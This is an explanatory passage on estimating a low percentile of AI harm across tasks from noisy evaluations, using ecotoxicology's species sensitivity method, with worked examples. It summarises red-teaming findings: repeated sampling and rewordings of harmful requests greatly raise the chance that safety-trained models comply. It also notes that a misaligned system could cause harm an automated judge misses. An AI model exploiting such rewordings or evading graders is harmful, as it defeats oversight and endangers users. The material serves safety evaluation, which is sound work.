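# Estimating a low percentile of AI harm across tasks from noisy evaluation results

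## What is a low percentile of harm across tasks?

A low percentile of harm across tasks is a safety measure that gives the amount of use at which an AI system begins to cause harm on the tasks where it does so most easily. Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems on large collections of tasks, from answering medical questions to editing a company's software, and usually report an average score. A system with a good average can still fail quickly on a few tasks, so a hospital or software firm that plans to run it thousands of times also needs to know how soon it will cause harm on the worst ones.

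An evaluator estimates a low percentile of harm by measuring how readily the system causes harm on each task, combining the results into one distribution across tasks, and finding a point near its lower end. The results are noisy and there are often few tasks, so much of the work is judging how reliable the estimate is.

*Exposure* is how much people use or rely on the system in a task. The simplest measure is the number of runs, or complete attempts at the task. A task's *harm threshold* is the exposure at which harm on that task reaches a stated level, here a 50% chance of at least one harmful outcome. The *fifth-percentile threshold* is the exposure at which 5% of tasks have reached their harm thresholds. If it is 20 runs, then after 20 runs on every task, one task in twenty has had at least a 50% chance of causing harm. A lower value means a less safe system. The 5% is a convention from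 ecotoxicology, the study of how chemicals affect wildlife. Whether a percentile should settle a safety decision at all is a separate question.

### From harm rates to harm thresholds

Evaluations usually yield a harm rate, the share of runs that end in harm, and a short calculation turns it into a threshold. If each run on a task causes harm with probability p, independently of the other runs, then n runs all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful outcome is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the same expression for the chance that a language model solves a mathematics problem at least once in repeated attempts. Setting the chance to one half and solving for n gives the threshold:

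n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), which is about 0.69 / p when p is small.

A task with one harmful run in 100 has a threshold of 69 runs, and a task with one in 1,000 has a threshold of about 693. These thresholds are lower than 1/p, the number of runs at which the expected number of harmful outcomes is one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/p in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is only about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

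An evaluator who wants a stricter level, such as a 10% chance of harm, multiplies every threshold by ln 0.9 / ln 0.5, or about 0.15. This doesn't change the order of the tasks or the distances between them on a logarithmic scale.

In this formula, the threshold falls as p rises, so the tasks with the lowest thresholds have the highest harm rates, and the fifth percentile of thresholds corresponds to the 95th percentile of harm rates. Safety papers tend to use harm rates, so the worst tasks are at the high percentiles. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, reports quantiles of harm probability up to the 99th percentile for 700 prompts, along with the usual share of prompts with a harmful response. Its probabilities come from a classifier that grades one response per prompt. They measure the classifier's confidence that the response is harmful, so they can't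 be used as p, the frequency of harm over many runs.

The assumption that runs are independent can fail, because runs that share a faulty configuration or build on one another's output tend to go wrong together. A task on which p is truly zero has no threshold.

### An invented example with ten tasks

In this invented example, an evaluator has tested a system on ten tasks and estimated a harm threshold for each. Thresholds can differ by factors of hundreds, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, where an increase of 1 means ten times as many runs.

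| Task | log₁₀ threshold | Threshold in runs | Harm rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 16 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 79 | 0.87% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 126 | 0.55% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 316 | 0.22% |
| 7 | 2.7 | 501 | 0.14% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 794 | 0.087% |
| 9 | 3.2 | 1,585 | 0.044% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3,981 | 0.017% |

The ten logarithms have a mean of 2.40, which corresponds to 251 runs, and a standard deviation of 0.735. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.4, a factor of about 2.5 in runs. The range within one standard error of task 1's estimate is 6 to 40 runs, and task 2's estimate is 40, so the evaluator cannot be sure which task causes harm sooner.

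### Why an average hides the most easily harmed tasks

The average harm rate over the ten tasks is 0.83% per run, and task 1 alone accounts for about half of it. A second system with a harm rate of 0.83% on every task would have the same average, but none of its tasks would reach the threshold before 83 runs, while the first system reaches it on task 1 after 16. Averaging the thresholds misleads in the other direction. Their average is 764 runs, and by then seven of the ten tasks have passed their thresholds.

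In measured data, too, ranking models by their average risk can give a different order from ranking them by their worst results. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to grade the answers that eleven models, including two of the graders, gave to 901 socially sensitive prompts. It reported each model's mean risk score and its average score over the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher score on the worst 5% (3.78 against 3.50). These differences are small, and some neighbouring models could not be separated statistically. The scores are also relative and have no fixed relation to how often people come to harm.

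Angell and colleagues come closer to measuring a threshold, because they varied the number of answers per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five language models with safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the likeliest next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random, and an automated judge marked which were harmful. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. In four of the five models, the share of requests with a harmful answer crossed 5% somewhere between one answer and 10,000, and the single-answer score was a poor guide to where. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples, but less safe beyond 1,000. Because all of these requests ask for something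 harmful, the percentages do not apply to ordinary work.

Another problem with an average taken at high exposure is that it mostly reflects the safest tasks, while the fifth-percentile threshold concerns the least safe ones. This follows from an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues of repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts that ask for harmful content. For each item, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over items, that chance fell much more slowly, because a small group of items had tiny success rates. When success means harm, those items are the safest tasks.

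### Four sources of uncertainty

An estimate of the fifth-percentile threshold can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

*Measurement error* is the difference between a task's estimated harm threshold and its true one. It arises because the evaluator sees a limited number of runs, and it shrinks with more runs on the same task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, notes that a single run per task gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate. In the ten-task example, the typical size of the error is the standard error of 0.4.

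*Between-task spread* is the real variation in harm thresholds from task to task. It would remain even if the evaluator ran every task a million times, and without it a low percentile would equal the average. The observed standard deviation of 0.735 includes both this spread and measurement error, so it tends to overstate how much the tasks differ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made a similar distinction for accuracy scores. Its *New Report*, released in February 2026, describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about the validity of arguments. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each set. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. With harm rates in place of accuracy, that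 kind of variation between questions produces a few tasks with very low thresholds.

Testing only ten tasks adds a separate source of uncertainty. Another ten from the same source would have a different lowest threshold and a different spread, and a sample of ten can easily include none of the 5% of tasks that are most easily harmed. To reduce this uncertainty, the evaluator has to test more tasks rather than repeat runs on the original ten.

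*Shared error* shifts the results of many tasks in the same direction. For example, an automated grader that overlooks half of all harmful outcomes halves every measured harm rate and so roughly doubles every threshold. In the ten-task example, each logarithm would rise by 0.3 and the standard deviation would stay at 0.735, so the evaluator could not detect the fault from the ten numbers. More runs or more tasks would not correct it. The evaluator would need an outside check, such as having experts grade a sample of the same outputs. Angell and colleagues list their automated judge's fallibility as a limitation of their method, and add that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that such a judge fails to detect. Abhishek and colleagues present their scores as conditional on their choice of three judges, because two of them were also being tested.

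### The tasks tested and the tasks they stand for

Five per cent of ten tasks is half a task, so a fifth-percentile threshold from a test of that size can only be a claim about a larger population of tasks, of which the ten are a sample.

NIST makes a similar distinction for accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's comparison of the two, using data from 22 language models, the uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about the lower tail require the same care, and probably more, because only a few of the tested tasks lie near the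 tail.

The population also depends on what counts as one task. Zhang asks evaluators to state their unit and their target population before they compare anything. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning broadly the same, and estimated the harm probability of every version. For the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, while the most harmful of its 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.19. The threshold dropped from about 745,000 runs to between three and four. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap somewhat, though noise alone would hardly account for five orders of magnitude. The threshold is therefore far lower if the task is the request in any phrasing a user might choose than if it is one exact sentence, but the evaluator has to sample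 phrasings to find that lower threshold.

Evaluators cannot ethically test some tasks in the population, such as building a biological weapon with an AI system's help, so they substitute safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that results on proxies do not always predict results on the real tasks. They propose that evaluators show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before extending its results to more distant ones. Until evaluators have done so, a fifth percentile estimated from proxy results describes only the proxy tasks.

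### The model from ecotoxicology

Ecotoxicologists solve the same statistical problem with species in place of tasks and the concentration of a chemical in place of exposure. For each of several species, they estimate the concentration that kills half of the organisms or has some other stated effect. They then fit a distribution to those values, the *species sensitivity distribution* (SSD), and take its fifth percentile, the *HC5*, as the concentration hazardous to 5% of species. Rizzi, Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach*, explain that an HC5 based on lethal concentrations is below the half-lethal concentration of 95% of species, provided that the tested species represent the rest. They divide the HC5 by a safety margin of 5 to derive a concentration with no expected effect. The closest study to the ten-task example is *How to account for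 the uncertainty from standard toxicity tests*, on herbicides, by Charles, Wu and Ducrot (2021). For each of seven products, they had data on ten plant species at five application rates and in an untreated control group. They estimated the rate that halved survival, emergence or growth in each species, and the uncertainty of that rate. From these estimates they calculated the *HR5*, the equivalent of the HC5 when exposure is an application rate. Some plants hardly reacted to the highest rate, so the researchers could tell only that the threshold for those plants was above it, just as AI evaluators can when a task produces no harm in any run.

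Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that applies this whole procedure to AI harm. The closest is *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It fits a distribution of harm probabilities across prompts, allowing for sampling noise, and calculates how many attempts it takes for a model to fail on 95% of the prompts. A fifth-percentile threshold would instead concern the first 5% of prompts on which the model fails.

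Treating tasks like species is thus an analogy, and it could fail in several ways. A herbicide acts through a plant's physiology, and Charles and colleagues had to estimate how steeply the effect rises with the dose for each species. By contrast, the formula for repeated runs assumes that nothing builds up inside the system and that harm becomes more likely only because it has more chances to occur. Test designers may also choose tasks because they are easy to grade or because they expect trouble there, and neither method produces a random sample. Fitting tasks with the log-normal curve that Charles and colleagues used for plants would require separate evidence, as would assuming that the tasks' thresholds are independent of one another.

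## What does the evaluation of a single task tell us, and how noisy is it?

Evaluating a single task gives a count of harmful outcomes, which often leaves the harm threshold uncertain by a factor of ten or more when there are only a few dozen runs. If a system causes harm in 3 of 20 runs, the estimated harm rate is 15%, which puts the threshold at 4.3 runs. The exact 95% interval for the rate, calculated with the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is 3.2% to 37.9%. If the true rate were 3.2%, 20 runs would produce three or more harmful outcomes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 37.9%, they would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The corresponding interval for the threshold is about 1.5 to 21 runs.

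The relative width of the interval depends mainly on how many harmful outcomes the evaluator has seen, and much less on the number of runs. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, gives exact intervals for counts of safety failures. Human raters found 3 failures in 90 of one model's responses, a rate of 3.3% with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. The upper end is about 14 times the lower, slightly worse than the factor of 12 for 3 in 20. Across all 360 responses the raters found 13 failures, and the factor fell to about three. (These were responses in different cases, so the rates are not those of one task.)

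When harm is rare, the standard error of a threshold's base-10 logarithm is roughly 0.43/√k, where k is the number of harmful outcomes. Three harmful outcomes give a standard error of 0.25, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 19. The safest task in the ten-task example has a harm rate of 0.017%, so an evaluator would need about 110,000 runs to see 19 harmful outcomes on it. That example assumed a standard error of 0.4, which corresponds to only one or two harmful outcomes per task.

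### When no run causes harm

If none of the 20 runs causes harm, the estimated rate is zero and the formula gives no threshold. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit for the rate by setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n runs without harm, to 5%. For 20 runs, this one-sided 95% limit is 13.9%. The corresponding limit for the threshold is simple:

lower limit for n₅₀ = n × ln 0.5 / ln 0.05, or about 0.23 n.

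Twenty harmless runs therefore show only that the threshold exceeds about 4.6 runs, barely above the 4.3 runs estimated for the task with three harmful outcomes. To show that a threshold exceeds 1,000 runs, the evaluator needs more than 4,300 harmless runs.

In this case, the evaluator knows only that the threshold lies above 4.6 runs and has no upper limit for it, so the result is *censored*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for harmful text, where the exact method returns a lower bound of zero for the harm probability when no sample is harmful. Fitting a distribution to a mix of censored results and ordinary estimates requires a separate method.

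Published results of zero are often harder to interpret than this one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks rather than attempts, with up to 30 attempts allowed at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If all attempts at a task are independent, failure in all five is compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and failure in all 30 with a rate of up to 9.5%. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even less informative, because one event in 300 also rounds to 0%.

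Some evaluations run each task only once. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise on data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity, based its results on a single run for each combination of language and model. If a task's only run is harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is 95%, which leaves the task's threshold almost entirely unknown.

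### Measuring harm at several exposures

So far, the threshold has come from a harm rate per run and the assumption that runs are independent. An evaluator can avoid part of that assumption by measuring harm at several exposures, such as sessions of different lengths, and fitting a curve. A common choice is the log-logistic curve:

H(x) = 1 / (1 + (x₅₀/x)^β)

H(x) is the chance of harm at exposure x, x₅₀ is the harm threshold, and β sets how steeply the risk rises. The log-odds of harm are linear in the logarithm of exposure, ln[H/(1 − H)] = β(ln x − ln x₅₀), so ordinary logistic regression can fit the curve.

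Suppose an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) answers emails in sessions of four lengths, with 20 sessions at each length.

| Emails per session | Sessions with harm | Log-logistic fit | Constant risk per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6% | 7% |
| 30 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 19% | 19% |
| 100 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 51% | 51% |
| 300 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 88% |

The fitted threshold is 98 emails, with a 95% interval of roughly 62 to 155, and β is about 1.24. The last column assumes the same threshold but a constant risk for each email. Twenty sessions per length are too few to distinguish the two curves, and near the threshold the choice of curve makes little difference. It matters more far below the threshold, where the chance of harm reaches 1% after 2.4 emails on the log-logistic curve but after 1.4 if the risk is constant. An evaluator who cares about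 a 1% chance of harm should therefore test short sessions directly.

The tested exposures also have to range from below the threshold to above it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) varied a different quantity, the number of critical pieces of evidence missing from an agent's task, across 300 task pairs. On some tasks the agent acted unsafely even with all the evidence, and on others it never acted unsafely, whichever pieces were missing. If the benchmark had varied exposure instead and found the same pattern, the threshold would be below the tested range for the first kind of task and above it for the second. Both results would be censored, meaning they would give only a bound on the threshold.

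### Does the risk stay constant during a run?

An agent's work may become riskier as a run goes on if early mistakes compound, or safer if the difficult steps come first. The best available data measure success at tasks rather than harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits a log-logistic curve relating agents' success to the time a person needs for each task. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time explained these results, but in 2026 he concluded from further fits that the risk declines as a task goes on.

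Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve across different tasks cannot support the claim that risk declines over time. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk among surviving runs falls from 5.5% in the first minute to about 1.5% after 30 minutes, because by then most runs on the riskier tasks have failed.

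Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to get through two ten-minute runs as one twenty-minute run. If the risk rises during a run, the agent is less likely to get through the single long run. Zhao writes the accumulated risk as proportional to t^k, where t is time, so the risk is constant when k = 1 and rises when k > 1. The chance that two runs of length t both succeed then equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) t succeeds. Comparing the success curve for one run with the curve for two runs both succeeding gives an estimate of 1/k.

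Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, the other with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above one, so the data gave no evidence of declining risk. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals lay below one for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one, which points to rising risk. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, the intervals lay below one for none of ten.

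These results do not settle how an agent's risk changes within a run. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so Zhao must assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Another explanation is that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. The runs also record failure, and an agent can fail without harming anyone.

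An evaluator should not extrapolate from short sessions to long ones without checking how the risk changes over time. Suppose an agent causes harm in 5% of ten-minute sessions. If the risk is constant, the chance of harm reaches 50% after 135 minutes of continuous work. If the risk rises over time with k = 1.5, which matches the median of Zhao's main estimates for the newer release, it reaches 50% after 57 minutes. The formula for separate runs is unaffected, because it needs only the total risk of each run and independence between runs.

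### How much results vary from run to run

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the uncertainty in test scores into two parts. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the choice of questions. Only prediction noise matters for the threshold of one task. Wang estimated both from millions of question-level results, mostly by comparing pairs of models on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. Averaging results over five successive versions of the model from each run raised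 the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends on the settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On the programming test CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. Wang's data all concern whether answers are correct, and comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty, so these results don't show that harm thresholds vary less between tasks than between runs.

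Agents that work for several minutes can be just as inconsistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The configurations differed in the model, the time limit, the information supplied and two other settings. Each was run five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in total. On the three tasks for which a common score could be calculated, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance among genuine attempts, and about 61% among all completed runs. These percentages would change with a different range of configurations.

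Results differed widely between tasks. On the galaxy task, 54% of completed runs failed to do clearly better than a trivial answer, compared with 0.5% on a task about DNA sequences. Of the settings the researchers varied, the information given to the agent had the largest effect on the score. A harm threshold therefore applies to a particular configuration, and an evaluator who tests one configuration but deploys another has not measured the threshold for the deployed system.

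The exact interval allows for ordinary chance variation between independent runs with the same harm rate, but real results can vary more. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML workshop, 2026), Buran and Čadek modelled repeated results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They started with a Rasch model, which predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They then replaced the binomial distribution with a *beta-binomial*, in which the success rate itself varies around the predicted value. This fitted both sets of results much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reports the same pattern in repeated passes over the same code.

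If the outcomes of any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the rate measured over n runs is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. With 20 runs and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 2.9, so the 20 runs carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Twenty runs without harm would then show only that the threshold exceeds about 1.6 runs, rather than the 4.6 they would show if they were independent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of runs would carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

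A better beta-binomial fit could mean that runs are correlated in this way, but it can also arise because an agent is unusually good or bad at a particular task, so that its true rate differs from the model's prediction. In that case the runs may still be independent and the exact interval for the task still valid. Zhao checked for correlation more directly by comparing runs from the same batch with runs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation within batches was close to zero in both METR releases, with upper limits of 0.09 and 0.12, though the test had little power to detect a correlation of 0.1. Spreading runs over several days and restarting the software between them is an easy precaution.

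Repeating an evaluation averages out only the random error in its score. In *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, Jo and Wilson (2026) write an observed score as the sum of the true value, random error, and systematic shifts from the phrasing, the model's settings and the context. Even 1,000 runs of one wording therefore don't show how much rewording the task would shift the score.

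### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An evaluator with thousands of outputs usually asks another language model to grade them. The grader has a *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and a *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is p, then

flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives the correction:

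p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for failure rates. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and it assumes that the grader is more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) gives an example in which harm is rare. Human annotators labelled 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for four categories of harm, making 5,000 decisions, and GPT-5 graded the same responses. The annotators found harm in 146 decisions, or 2.9%. GPT-5 missed 76 of these and flagged 233 harmless ones, so it flagged 303 in all, or 6.1%. Its true-positive rate was 47.9% and its false-positive rate 4.8%, so the corrected rate is (6.06 − 4.80) / (47.9 − 4.80) = 2.9%. This necessarily matches the annotators' rate, because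 the error rates come from the same 5,000 decisions. If these were the results for one task, the uncorrected threshold would be 11 runs and the true threshold 23.

Although this grader missed more than half of the harm, it made the system look less safe than it was. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw harm rate is too high when the true rate p is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when p is above it. With GPT-5's error rates, the crossover is at 8.4%. On a task with a true harm rate of 0.1%, the same grader would flag 4.8% of outputs, and the apparent threshold would be 14 runs instead of 693. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the developers of an educational product had this problem. Once real failures became rare, a false-positive rate of 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber them.

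The correction removes the bias only as well as the evaluator knows the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in their confidence interval. When harm is rare and there are many graded outputs, its largest contribution to the standard error is approximately

√[FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀] / (TPR − FPR),

where m₀ is the number of harmless outputs that people have checked. With GPT-5's error rates and 200 checked outputs, this is 3.5 percentage points, which is useless for a task with a 1% harm rate. Reducing it to half a point takes almost 10,000. A weak grader makes matters worse, because the denominator shrinks, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

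Error rates differ too much between graders for one grader's rates to be used for another. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 language models judged conversations between people and AI companions, and their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. The same grader's error rates can also change from task to task. Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when the share of harmful outputs changes, as long as the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs stay the same.

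The formula breaks down when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. The automated check flagged none of them, so the corrected estimate was zero or negative, even though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When harm is rare, it helps to have people review every flagged output to remove false positives, and a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how much the grader misses.

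### Estimates from milestones and expert help

Some outcomes are so rare that an evaluator may never see one in a practical number of complete runs. For dangerous tasks that an agent seldom finishes, Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2024 to divide the task into *milestones*. The evaluator estimates the chance of completing each milestone once the previous ones are done, then multiplies these estimates. If a task has two milestones with a 5% chance each, its overall success rate is 0.25%. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the variance of the overall estimate is between nine and ten times lower than with 100 complete runs.

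In 2024, researchers tried the method on ten small agent tasks with older OpenAI models, repeating each task and milestone 100 times. The estimates agreed well with the measured success rates on nine tasks when the agent had to pass every milestone in order. But when any correct final answer counted, as it would for a real user, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's interval on seven of the ten tasks. The method underestimated success because the agents had found solutions that bypassed the milestones. On one task it gave 0.1%, while 3% of complete runs reached the correct answer. If success means harm, the estimated threshold for that task is 693 runs and the measured one is 23. The same task's estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3% when its second milestone began from a solution written by a person, so the choice of starting point also matters.

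When the agent never completed a milestone, DeepMind had an expert choose among several possible next steps. The estimated chance of success was lower the further down the list the expert had to look, but even choosing the first option halved it. Adding ten trivial steps to a task would therefore divide the estimate by about 1,000 while hardly changing the agent's real chance of success. On the ten tasks, these estimates were barely related to measured success. The researchers suggested using the share of proposed steps that made progress, which came closer on some tasks but still gave 8% on one where the measured rate was 20%.

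*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the conditions for such estimates more explicit. It identifies multiplying milestone probabilities as a form of *multilevel splitting*, a 1951 technique for rare events. It also derives limits on the risk of a whole campaign of attempts, but these hold only under a stated model of how attempts restart and what the agent loses when an attempt fails. For an ordinary task with many possible routes to harm, the evaluator still needs complete runs to check whether the milestones cover those routes.

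## How is a distribution fitted across tasks and its low percentile read off?

The usual method is to fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of the tasks' harm thresholds and find the point with 5% of the distribution below it. The calculation needs only the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. For the ten tasks in the example, it gives a fifth-percentile threshold of about 15.5 runs, before accounting for measurement error.

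Ecotoxicologists developed the method in the 1980s because they could not measure safe concentrations directly. *Guidelines for Deriving Numerical National Water Quality Criteria* (Stephen, Mount and colleagues, 1985) set out an early version for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which still uses it. According to the guidelines, researchers would ideally add the chemical to many unpolluted bodies of water and look for the highest concentration without unacceptable effects, but this is not feasible. A 1987 paper by Kooijman led Dutch regulators to adopt species sensitivity distributions, according to Hickey's *Ecotoxicological Risk Assessment* (2010). Australia and New Zealand followed in 2000, the European Union agreed on a common approach in 2005, and Canada came to prefer the method in 2007. Under the European guidance that Hickey describes, the data should cover at least ten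 species, and preferably 15, from eight taxonomic groups.

### From ten thresholds to one percentile

The evaluator starts with one threshold per task and takes its base-10 logarithm. The next step is to calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s of the logarithms. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so

log₁₀(fifth-percentile threshold) = m − 1.645 s.

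For the ten tasks this is 2.40 − 1.645 × 0.735 = 1.19, and 10^1.19 is about 15.5 runs.

To estimate other percentiles, only the multiplier changes. *Derivation of Soil Ecological Criteria for Copper in Chinese Soils* uses the first percentile for nature reserves, the fifth for farmland, the 20th for housing and the 40th for industrial land, and treats the choice as a regulatory decision. For the ten tasks, those percentiles are 4.9, 15.5, 60 and 164 runs. The curve also gives the share of tasks affected at a chosen exposure. At 100 runs the share is 29%, close to the three tasks in ten with thresholds below 100.

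The estimate of 15.5 runs is slightly below the lowest threshold in the data, 15.8 runs. *Residues, Distributions, Sources, and Ecological Risks of OCPs in the Water* uses a common plotting method that places the ith lowest of n values at a cumulative share of i/(n + 1). This puts the lowest of ten tasks at 9% and the lowest of 19 at 5%. With fewer than 19 tasks, the fifth percentile falls below the data, so its estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve there.

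Hickey points out that the formula overestimates the percentile on average, because a small sample tends to understate the standard deviation. For ten tasks with this spread, the bias is about 8%, much smaller than the uncertainty from having so few tasks. Accounting for that uncertainty requires a confidence bound.

### What the steps assume about tasks

When ecotoxicologists have several results for one species, they usually take the geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale. Doing the same for tasks can be misleading. Rewording the request about xenophobia lowered its threshold from about 745,000 runs to fewer than four. The geometric mean is roughly 1,600 runs, which is far from the threshold for either wording.

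All the thresholds must also refer to the same kind and level of harm. Hickey notes that risk assessors generally require toxicity results for the same effect, or for a set of effects that experts can justify combining. If a distribution mixed thresholds for leaked passwords with thresholds for badly formatted tables, it would be hard to say what harm its fifth percentile referred to.

Ecotoxicologists take logarithms of their data because this brings the distribution closer to normal and makes the spread more even, and because it is the convention in their field. This step excludes any task that produced no harm, because its threshold is known only to exceed some limit, so there is no single value to take the logarithm of.

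The fitted curve describes a wider population of tasks only if the tested tasks are independent draws from it. Ecotoxicologists seldom meet this condition either, because they tend to test species that are easy to keep in a laboratory. The fit also counts each task once, however often people perform it, so the fifth percentile refers to 5% of the kinds of task. Those tasks could make up most of a hospital's use of the system or almost none of it.

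### Why the choice of curve matters most in the tail

Fox, van Dam and colleagues explain in *Recent Developments in Species Sensitivity Distribution Modeling* (2021) that no theory in ecotoxicology determines the shape of the distribution. They compare a triangular and a log-normal distribution, both with a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 19.5. At a concentration of 1.5, 3% of species are affected under the triangular distribution and 0.4% under the log-normal.

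The ten tasks show the same problem. The table gives the results of fitting four common distributions by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed thresholds most probable.

| Distribution | Median, runs | Fifth percentile, runs | First percentile, runs | AICc weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 251 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 0.354 |
| Log-logistic | 251 | 15.3 | 3.2 | 0.260 |
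| Weibull | 323 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.224 |
| Gamma | 382 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.162 |

The log-normal estimate is 17.9 runs here rather than 15.5 because maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by ten instead of nine, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.697. The largest and smallest medians differ by a factor of 1.5, the fifth percentiles by 3.4 and the first percentiles by about 20. A first percentile below one run means that, on that curve, more than 1% of tasks have at least a 50% chance of causing harm on the first run, which the data neither support nor refute.

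The curves diverge because they approach zero at different speeds. Far down the tail, each tenfold reduction in exposure divides the share of affected tasks by about 11 on the log-logistic curve, 5 on the Weibull curve and 4 on the gamma curve. The divisor keeps growing on the log-normal curve. If the log-logistic and log-normal curves have the same standard deviation, they nearly coincide at the fifth percentile, where the standard deviation is multiplied by 1.623 for the log-logistic and 1.645 for the log-normal. *Comprehensive Ecological Risk Assessment of Heavy Metals Based on Species Sensitivity Distribution* uses the log-logistic curve, whose thicker tail has more effect at the first percentile.

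The Burr type III distribution adds a third parameter, k, to the log-logistic:

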